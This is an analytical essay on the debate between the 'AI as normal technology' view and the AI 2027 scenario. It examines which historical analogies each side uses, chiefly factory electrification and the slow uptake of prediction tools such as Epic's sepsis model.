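# Selective historical analogies in the argument that AI is a normal technology

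## The dispute over which history AI should be compared with

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence will change economies and societies over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Two weeks earlier, five other writers had published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research, overtakes the best humans and then transforms the economy in about a year. They were the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the essayist Scott Alexander, the professional forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Commentators have since treated the two works as a pair. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* gives the columnist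 Ezra Klein as an example.

Both groups predict how AI will go by comparing it with past events or technologies, but they choose different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, point to electricity, the internet and the slow uptake of earlier prediction software. The AI 2027 authors answer that this history is full of unusually slow and cautious adopters. They prefer to compare AI with the growth of ChatGPT, the conversion of American factories to war production in the Second World War, and the arrival of a more capable species.

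### Decades, or about a year

Kokotajlo summarized the AI 2027 story in a debate with Narayanan, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). (The Bankless transcript swaps the two men's names, but the Limitless Podcast transcript of the same conversation has them right.) In the story, AI companies first automate coding, which speeds up their research. They then build systems that can do the whole research process, and the even faster research leads to superintelligence. Kokotajlo defined superintelligence as an AI agent better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, even if only slightly at some. The scenario places all this in 2027 and the upheaval in the wider economy in 2028. By the time of the debate, Kokotajlo expected the same sequence of events about a year later.

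He also explained where the speeds come from. For AI research, AI 2027 surveyed researchers at AI companies about how much slower their work would go with less computing power. A company whose AI workers think thirty times faster than people, on the same hardware, is rather like a company that does everything thirty times faster with a thirtieth of the computing power. The survey answers could therefore be used to estimate how much limited computing power would reduce the thirtyfold gain. AI 2027 combined this estimate with a second one, built from the separate steps of research, then lowered the result slightly to reach a speed-up of roughly 25 times.

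For rocketry, plumbing and the rest of the economy, they relied on history instead of such a calculation. They scaled down the time American industry had needed to convert to war production. This led Kokotajlo to expect a fully automated economy about a year after superintelligence, "rather than something like 20 years". By automated he meant that the mines, factories and chip plants, taken together, could keep growing without human involvement.

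Narayanan, by contrast, told the Bankless hosts that by 2030 a few occupations might face radical change or heavy losses, but in most jobs tasks would be automated gradually, one by one. He expected faster disruption in education, art and people's attachments to AI companions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Kapoor present change over decades as their median outcome, without giving probabilities, and they don't try to predict much beyond that. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

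The two forecasts overlap more than their reputations suggest, and both are consistent with an unremarkable economy in 2027. When Narayanan said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, Kokotajlo replied that he thought so too, because in his scenario the capabilities build up inside the AI companies before they reach anyone else.

They also measure from different starting points. Kokotajlo's year begins once superintelligence exists, whereas Narayanan's decades have already begun, and he doubts that superintelligence is coming at all. He argued that computation is what limits people in chess, so a machine can far surpass them, but that most work is more like writing. Readers disagree about what good writing is, some of the missing knowledge would require experiments on people, and there is a limit to how persuasive a text can be. Kokotajlo eventually asked whether Narayanan held two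 separate beliefs, that superintelligence was not near and that it would not transform the economy quickly even if it were, and Narayanan said yes. Precedents about adoption bear on the second belief but do much less to settle the first.

### Four stages, and a delay in the last two

Car insurance can illustrate the terms used in this dispute. To price a policy for a nineteen-year-old, an insurer looks up past drivers who resemble the customer. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed in a year is the base rate. The insurer could instead have grouped the customer with owners of the same car, or with residents of the same town, and got a different rate. Now suppose the insurer adds an AI claims assistant to its phone app. Deployment takes one night, after which every customer has the assistant. Diffusion takes longer because customers have to get into the habit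 of filing claims through it, claims staff have to change how they work, and managers and regulators have to settle who approves payments.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives decades as the timescale for AI's diffusion. It compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most industries use and which keep improving.

Their account of the process adapts the older diffusion-of-innovations theory. In a slide deck for a World Bank conference, titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, Narayanan gave an example, a measure and some obstacles for each of four stages.

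| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that raise AI's capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | Capability runs ahead of reliability |
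| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation, such as software written for a single user | Economic indicators | The difficulty of reorganising firms and rewriting rules |

Diffusion covers the last two rows. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. A good result at one stage can mean little at the next. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's daily work.

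The last two stages are expected to be slow partly because they depend on how quickly people adapt. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that deployment has become nearly instantaneous, and they contrast this with getting online in the 1990s. Households then waited for computer prices to fall, tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and later bought a slow connection to a web with few sites. They learned as the service improved. Chatbot users don't get this gradual introduction and have to decide repeatedly whether to use the chatbot for the task at hand. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster. They gave no measurement of the speedup and promised a fuller analysis later.

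Adaptation is also difficult because nobody can do it alone. One person can learn a new tool in an evening, but changing liability law or the way a hospital divides its work requires many people to agree, including some who stand to lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

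In the Bankless debate, Narayanan argued that bottlenecks limit the gains from speeding up one step of a process. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times more productive, since an instant search replaced a trip to the library. But looking things up was only one of many steps, and the others still limited how fast the work got done. Likewise, speeding up surgery does not speed up everything else a hospital does. Narayanan applied the same reasoning to whole economies, in which the least productive sector ends up holding back the rest.

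Kokotajlo accepted that bottlenecks exist at every step, but argued that a capable enough organisation can sometimes avoid the slow step altogether by doing the job another way. This is the main point of dispute in the four-stage account. The stages describe how existing firms and professions absorb a tool, and those firms and professions cause most of the delay. If someone builds new factories or companies around AI from the start, the old arrangements matter less, although safety rules, construction times and the law still apply.

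### Who complained about what

The argument predates both AI 2027 and the normal-technology essay, which came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had appeared together on Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* on November 11, 2024. After the two publications, Lifland debated Kapoor on May 6, and Bankless released a debate between Kokotajlo and Narayanan on June 4. That summer the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's reply on behalf of the AI 2027 team, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded on September 9. On November 12, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together writers from both camps. Kapoor and Kokotajlo debated in June 2026 at a live edition of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork.

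The charge that the normal-technology authors chose their history selectively is a composite, and its parts come from two people.

Narayanan and Kapoor had supported their forecast with evidence that hospitals, courts and insurers still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals. Alexander replied that they were "only looking at the most conservative actors", and that the most aggressive actors would set the speed of adoption. He meant the AI companies themselves, the military and the government, especially politicians and their staff. His criticism of their coverage was fair in the case of the military, since Narayanan and Kapoor had openly left military AI out of their analysis.

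In the same reply he wrote that AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever". He was referring to chatbots that people already use, often against company policy, and he attributed their spread to AI being general and humanlike enough to fit into a job the way a paralegal or a staffer would. Others often leave out the word "appears" when they repeat his claim.

Alexander objects to the choice of adopters, not to the history of electricity. His opponents had compared what lies beyond their forecast to the coming of electricity after the Industrial Revolution, and from this he inferred that they might be thinking of a gap of 50 to 100 years. He labelled this a guess, but it shows how easily a loose comparison can be turned into a number that his opponents never gave.

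Kokotajlo's comparisons are more dramatic. In the June debate, he cited wartime conversion to explain his one-year estimate. He later asked Narayanan to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. In the opening paragraph of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this view of AI as something like a separate species.

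Kokotajlo also made an early version of the point about cautious adopters. Narayanan had described how Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its customer-service chatbot had misinformed. He argued that companies facing this kind of liability will move slowly until they find ways to control their systems. Kokotajlo agreed that most companies were cautious for now, and rightly so, but said that plenty of others were integrating AI anyway. He added that once superintelligence existed, the fear of losing to China would overwhelm any remaining caution. This last claim is a prediction about politics, and Alexander's evidence that doctors and programmers already use chatbots does not establish it.

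The debate between Lifland and Kapoor adds little on this point. According to dkalish's summary and commentary, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected industries to spend decades restructuring around AI, as they had around electricity and the internet. Lifland conceded that this was plausible but thought continued rapid progress much more likely. In that summary, the case for speed rests on the profit motive, the race between the United States and China, and special economic zones in which the two governments would lift the usual rules. It does not challenge Kapoor's choice of precedents.

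Narayanan named the problem most directly at the end of the June debate, when a Bankless host asked how two informed and earnest people could disagree so widely. He first said that people cannot agree even on what is happening now, such as whether AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did, which data could in principle settle. He then listed differences in method, starting with how much weight to put on "which kinds of historical analogies".

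### The reply of September 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis in general terms rather than answer Alexander point by point. They thought that he had mostly talked past them and that a point-by-point reply would talk past him too. They argued that a long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along the chain. They also argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, which cannot remove them by improving its own design.

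Narayanan and Kapoor also denied having sorted technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" ones and classed AI as normal. Their advice in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter was to treat AI as people treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. For the same reason, they asked readers not to change their minds over any single product. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and some came to favor the essay as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, because their forecast of slow impact never depended on capabilities stalling.

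The two sides do disagree directly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Alexander had called it the biggest disagreement between them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had barely discussed it because it would not overcome the outside bottlenecks. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

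The reply answers one reading of the complaint well. If the thesis is that AI capabilities have to pass through products, habits and institutions before they change much, then neither enthusiastic early users nor a fast-moving AI company refutes it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological. Kokotajlo accepts most of it when it is stated this generally, and he too expects time lags after superintelligence.

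But a causal chain gives only the order of the stages, and it is consistent with adaptation taking two years or forty. "Decades" is a much stronger claim, and to support it, "AI as Normal Technology" needs past cases with a known duration. The complaint about selection still applies to the choice of those cases, and it also applies to Kokotajlo's figure of a single year, which he took from a war. For adaptation, the slowest of the four stages, Narayanan's slide used the electrification of factories.

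## Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1899 motors still supplied only about 5% of the power for factory machinery, and manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers. Economists have since treated factory electrification as a standard example of a general-purpose technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor now apply it to AI. How well the comparison fits AI depends on why factories were slow to adopt motors and benefit from them.

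### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Warren Devine (1983) used the engineering journals of the time to reconstruct how manufacturers moved away from this system. They knew its drawbacks well. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, workers in a large plant had to maintain thousands of feet of shafting and belts, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

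At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement replaced the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The purpose was to use cheap water power from a dam upriver, and electricity was a convenient way to transmit it. For small workshops, the change could save money directly. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) quotes an 1891 lecturer who estimated that five horsepower of electric power for a day cost about as much as a day's wages for the man who tended a small steam engine. In large plants, steam usually remained cheaper.

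During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric, which made the motors, was probably the first to use this "group drive" on a large scale. Its plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A manufacturer could now shut down one department without stopping the others. Devine puts the typical saving in coal at 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product. The new freedom in designing the building was worth more. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to serve with belts from one central shaft.

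The last step was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. A motor shared by a group of machines had to cover only their average load, whereas an individual motor had to cover its machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and extend their buildings without rehanging shafts. Manufacturers who had switched to electric driving often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University.

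Unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The figures below, which Devine compiled from earlier studies, cover the whole transition.

| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) | How factories drove their machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 | Long shafts, a few of them turned by motors |
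| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 | Mostly long shafts, with group drive in some new plants |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | Group drive spreading |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | Group drive still common, unit drive gaining |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | Unit drive most common |

Output per hour rose 12% in the ten years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades and then recovered by half.

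The electric share is only a rough guide to how far factories had reorganised, because a motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as one mounted on a lathe. Nobody collected full data on which plants used which system, so Devine had to infer the date of the switch from indirect evidence, such as what engineers were still arguing about and how toolmakers built their machines. Unit drive also inflates the later shares somewhat, because it required extra capacity and many of its motors ran well below their limit.

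*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines the jump after 1919 using total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

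Changes in the labor market were another common cause of the productivity boom. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. David's 1990 paper, as summarized on the website *The Dynamo & the Computer*, links about half of the five-percentage-point rise in productivity growth to the growth of electric motor capacity. The forty years between the first motors and the productivity boom therefore partly reflect the history of wages and immigration, and a forecaster should not treat the whole interval as the time needed to adapt to a new technology.

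Early users of electric motors benefited before the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studied North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. Average wages also rose, but labour's share of income fell. Together with Crocker's reports, this suggests that national productivity stayed sluggish for so long partly because most factories had not yet electrified. If AI followed a similar pattern, both sides would look right for a while, because some firms would make large gains while the national statistics showed little change.

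### Why most factories waited

David and Wright explain the pace of electrification mainly by sunk capital. Steam engines and their shafts lasted for decades, and replacing them before they wore out rarely paid. One Maine shoe factory was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new premises than to firms that already generated their own power. The investment boom of the 1920s then produced many new plants, which owners could design around electricity from the start. On this account, the pace of electrification depended heavily on how often manufacturers built factories, and only partly on how good motors were.

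The supply of power was a separate problem. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but in 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it. Between those years, the utilities adopted large steam turbines, sent alternating current over longer distances and merged small local systems into regional ones. Real electricity prices began to fall substantially between about 1914 and 1917. The utilities had also largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to build regional networks and attract investors. *Gains from factory electrification* likewise attributes delays in North Carolina to the need for better transmission and access to finance.

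Manufacturers also had to learn what electricity was good for. As early as 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding was urging his colleagues to use it to distribute power within the plant as well as to deliver power to it. Devine found that engineers were still debating group drive and unit drive 35 years later. Toolmakers had built their machines to run from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. Some suppliers tried to speed up adoption, including Detroit Edison, which offered in 1905 to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free.

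Ausubel and Marchetti (1997), in *Elektron*, think that the way people thought was more of an obstacle than costs or engineering. That seems too harsh on the manufacturers. In 1926 a General Electric specialist, who had good reason to want to sell more motors, still found it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing a plant's operating conditions. Some of the hesitation was reasonable because the choice was close.

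Factories needed new buildings and new jobs to get the full benefit of electric motors. Unit drive worked best in single-storey plants where materials could move in a line, but careless or inexperienced workers could easily disrupt these plants. According to David and Wright, employers wanted people who could read, calculate and adapt to repeated changes in routine. American high schools had expanded in time to supply them. Britain's apprenticeship system was declining and nothing comparable had replaced it, which may help explain why British factories benefited less from the same technology.

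These causes overlapped, so the length of the delay depends on the starting point. Electric motors supplied half of factory power about 36 years after the first one was installed in a factory. Unit drive took 20 to 30 years to go from the first experiments, shortly before 1900, to general use. But once utilities could offer cheap power, in the mid-1910s, American factories took only about 15 years to reach an electric share of nearly 80%. Deriving a base rate for AI from this history requires deciding which of these starting points corresponds to the present.

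### The lesson Narayanan draws

Narayanan uses electrification to show why adaptation takes the longest of the four stages. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, he and his host discussed how early electrification brought factories little advantage until manufacturers realised that they could send power to small, specialised machines. He then offered an equivalent for AI. Today a software company builds one product, and thousands of clients adjust their work to fit it. If AI could write complex business software from a prompt, he suggested, developers would instead sit down with each client and generate software for that company, team or even individual employee. He expects this change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves.

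Factory electrification is a good example of the difference between a new tool and a new way of working. Programmers who use AI to write the same products faster are like the Taftville mill, which had a motor in the basement and the old shafts overhead. But it is less clear why changing how people work should take decades. A software company that wants to sell custom programs has to change its contracts, pricing and customer support, and a new company could start that way, whereas a factory owner had to put up a building. Narayanan takes his timescale from electrification, but a good part of that time went into building factories and power stations.

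MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor concede the comparison is flawed in some ways.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI

David and Wright thought factories were slow to electrify mainly because of sunk capital, and this is the cause that AI most clearly avoids, at least in office work. A law firm that starts using a chatbot keeps its computers, network and building, and it can cancel the subscription if the chatbot is useless. In his AI Futures Project reply, Alexander grants that industry is harder, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but he doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable and expects AI to help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy. The old problem therefore returns in the physical economy, where a plant that still works is expensive to abandon, however good its replacement is. AI 2027's comparison with American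 industry in the Second World War is partly meant to show how fast owners can move when they have a strong enough reason.

AI users started roughly where factories had arrived by 1917, buying from large central suppliers over existing lines, but those suppliers still have to build data centres. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes a massive increase in this construction and lists AI's enormous energy needs among the possible obstacles. These limits hardly affect a company whose staff ask a chatbot occasional questions, but they would matter much more to a company that wanted to hand most of its work to AI systems running day and night, and to an economy full of such companies.

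Know-how is still scarce, and managers arguing about where to use AI are in much the same position as the engineers of 1895. But unlike an electric motor, an AI model can draft a better floor plan, explain it and help write the software it requires. Good ideas can also spread quickly once somebody has worked them out. Ford was deliberately open about its assembly line methods, and other manufacturers adopted them widely during the 1920s. However, AI cannot easily work out from general knowledge how a particular workplace runs, such as which official steps people skip and whose approval actually counts.

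The redesign of jobs carries over most directly to AI. If AI drafts the reports that junior staff used to write, a firm has to decide who checks them, how the juniors will learn the trade and what it can still charge clients for. These changes require no construction, but employees and managers have to agree on them, and some of them will be worse off.

Liability was less of an obstacle for electricity than it is for AI. With group drive, belts no longer had to pass through holes in the floors and walls, so fires spread less easily, and Devine notes that many manufacturers got lower fire insurance premiums after the change. Adopting AI can instead expose a company to new liability, as it did for Air Canada after its chatbot's mistake. Motors gave no advice, so factories never had to settle who was responsible for it. In medicine and law, therefore, the comparison with factory electrification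 may make adopting AI look easier than it is, even though in other respects it makes adoption look too hard.

Steam engines and power stations account for part of the delay, and the rest is the time people needed to change jobs, contracts and rules. This second part matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but there is no separate figure for it in the American record, since all the causes acted at once. Other countries' experience helps a little, because they went through the same change under different conditions.

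### Faster the second time

Britain was late to build large power networks. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing had become about as electrified as American manufacturing. David and Wright's explanation is that a follower can adopt a technology that already works without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan had a much shorter age of steam, and from the mid-1920s its factories electrified about as fast as American ones.

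So the American delay came partly from going first. With AI, everyone is going first, because there is no finished AI-run insurance company for the others to copy. If one appears, its competitors might follow in closer to Britain's ten or fifteen years. But fast adoption didn't guarantee large productivity gains. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, which was still far below the American figure for the 1920s.

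The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much larger sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This lag measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, so it is not comparable to the equally long period between the first factory motors and the 78% share of 1929, which runs from first use to near-completion within a single country. On Comin and Hobijn's measure, the lag for chatbots was close to zero in much of the world, since anyone with an internet connection could use one. This supports the view in AI 2027 that new technologies now arrive quickly. It does not show how long firms then take to reorganise around them, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" refers to.

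The comparison with electricity was also tried once before, on computers. In 1999 David and Wright calculated that computers in the late 1980s had spread through the American economy about as far as electric motors had spread through its factories around 1900. They thought this was a fair reason not to give up on computers yet. But they warned against predicting that a productivity boom was bound to come, or that it would follow the same curve, because the path depended on business decisions and public policies not yet made.

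A boom followed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but it faded within about a decade, whereas the factory boom of the 1920s began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Someone using the history of electricity to forecast the effects of computers would therefore have been right about the delay but badly wrong about how long the boom would last.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

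Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb makes workers more productive once, and growth returns to normal when every workplace has one. A dynamo, which generates electric current, has longer-lasting effects because it keeps improving and its users keep inventing things around it, such as the new factory layouts. A microscope makes research more efficient, so it can raise the rate of growth for as long as researchers use it.

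They conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They are cautious about the timing because economies have usually been slow to absorb technologies this important. The evidence they had in September 2025 was mixed. In field tests, call centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. But in a McKinsey survey, more than 80% of the firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. The field tests used tools from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The survey result looks more like the situation in American factories around 1900, when electric motors worked but most firms had not yet reorganised to profit from them.

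The history of electric motors in factories can't show how much AI will speed up AI research, because motors never did research on motors. General Electric made motors and was among the first to fill its own plant with them, just as AI companies are now among the heaviest users of their own models. Better-organised workshops may have helped General Electric produce more motors, but they did not make its engineers invent new ones 25 times faster. AI 2027 predicts speed-ups of that size at AI companies whose models do the research.

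Narayanan has come closer to saying this himself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework was correct unless some future discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The 2025 reply to Alexander included a similar admission in a footnote. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The history of factory motors supports this part of his view, because the motors were on sale long before most manufacturers had a use for them that justified the expense.

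### What nobody could have predicted in 1760

Narayanan and Kapoor also use electricity in a separate argument about how far ahead it is worth looking. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and much of people's work consists of controlling it. They look no further ahead, on the grounds that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have foreseen electricity.

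If one treats the comparison as a measurement, Alexander's guess of 50 to 100 years is on the low side. Baily and colleagues date the initial impact of the factory system to the mid-eighteenth century and that of electricity to the early twentieth, about 150 years later. Even the first factory motor came more than a century after the first factories. But Narayanan and Kapoor were making a point about the limits of prediction, and an event that is impossible to foresee may still be close. The passage gives no reason to expect their advanced but manageable AI to last a decade, let alone a century.

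The length of the gap matters because the two sides recommend different actions. One of the six theses Alexander set out to refute was that society shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. Ignoring the next transformation for now is sensible if it is a century off, but if it might follow within a few years, waiting until it is clearly visible would leave little time to prepare.

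The comparison is also weak because nobody in 1760 was trying to build a power grid, whereas several companies today are openly trying to build AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI. The companies may fail, but people can already describe what they are attempting and consider what would happen if it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject scenarios of very rapid AI progress. The analogy with electricity depends on that judgement and adds no evidence for it.

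## Prediction tools in hospitals and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals and courts concerns AI itself, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing AI with electric motors. Institutions have long used software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, and most still rely on old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect newer AI to spread just as slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander attacks this precedent more directly than the others, arguing that doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for a decision from their institutions.

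### A list of about 50 tools

The evidence comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan also co-wrote. The team looked for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then help decide how to treat that person. They read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times, papers from a large machine learning conference, descriptions of data science competitions, and a few reports from industry and non-profits. These 387 sources yielded 47 possible examples. One was COMPAS, which courts use in deciding on release and bail. It estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years or fail to appear in court. Others assess families for the risk of child maltreatment, or rate job applicants, borrowers and people applying for life insurance.

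In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that most of these tools use simple models, usually a form of regression, with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and they found no transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They conclude that diffusion in this area lags decades behind innovation. They see safety as a major reason, because the less people understand a model, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. Regulators often enforce this caution, for example when they approve medical devices.

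The list is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it appears. Wang and colleagues compiled it to argue that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. Reading newspaper stories about algorithms is a sensible way to find controversial systems, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of what institutions use.

Old methods may also have survived because the new ones offered so little improvement. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a linear model with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which could use 137. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than regression, and it chose regression because people could interpret it. Much of what these tools try to predict may be unpredictable by any method, since some crimes, for instance, are impulsive. An institution that ignores a 1% improvement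 might still adopt a much better tool quickly.

### The sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the danger is a model from Epic, whose electronic record system many American hospitals use. Epic began offering the model around 2017 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable.

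In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's records. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 2,552 of the patients developed sepsis. The model missed two thirds of them, or roughly 1,700, and raised frequent false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

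The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had claimed between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors granted that the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The study's result also came from a single hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the same model, so the model did worse than chance in some places and as well as Epic had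 claimed in others.

Many hospitals were not careful in this episode, although Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why hospitals are careful. Hundreds of them adopted the model within about five years, before anyone had published a large independent test. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version only after the Michigan study and a series of news reports. The episode is poor evidence of slow adoption, though it is good evidence that a tool can do well in its developer's tests and badly in hospital use.

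The replacement of that model gives a better idea of the delay. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses a more complex method, boosted decision trees, and that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. So almost three years after a better model came out, about half of Epic's customers for this tool had not switched, which is slow for a software update but far short of decades.

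The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They advise each hospital to test even this better algorithm on its own patients and to plan how staff will handle the alerts.

### Chatbots without a purchasing committee

In his AI Futures Project reply, Alexander describes how a hospital would buy a prediction tool in the 2010s. The medical director sat through long meetings, made an official decision and paid the developer millions of dollars. The hospital then hired specialists to connect the tool to its systems and sent its doctors on training courses. He adds that even the boldest hospital is probably quite careful. A doctor who wants to use a chatbot, by contrast, can just open one. Alexander, who is a doctor, says he and a growning number of colleagues ask chatbots to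 check their treatment plans for problems.

His account of the purchase fits Epic's model less well, because Epic offered it as a ready-made part of a record system that hospitals already had. But the difference he points to is real. No individual doctor could have installed a sepsis model or had much use for one at home, so its spread depends on hospital managers. A chatbot is useful to one person from the first day, which means it can spread through the boldest individuals in a profession.

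Alexander supports this argument with three survey figures, and each measures something narrower than his wording implies.

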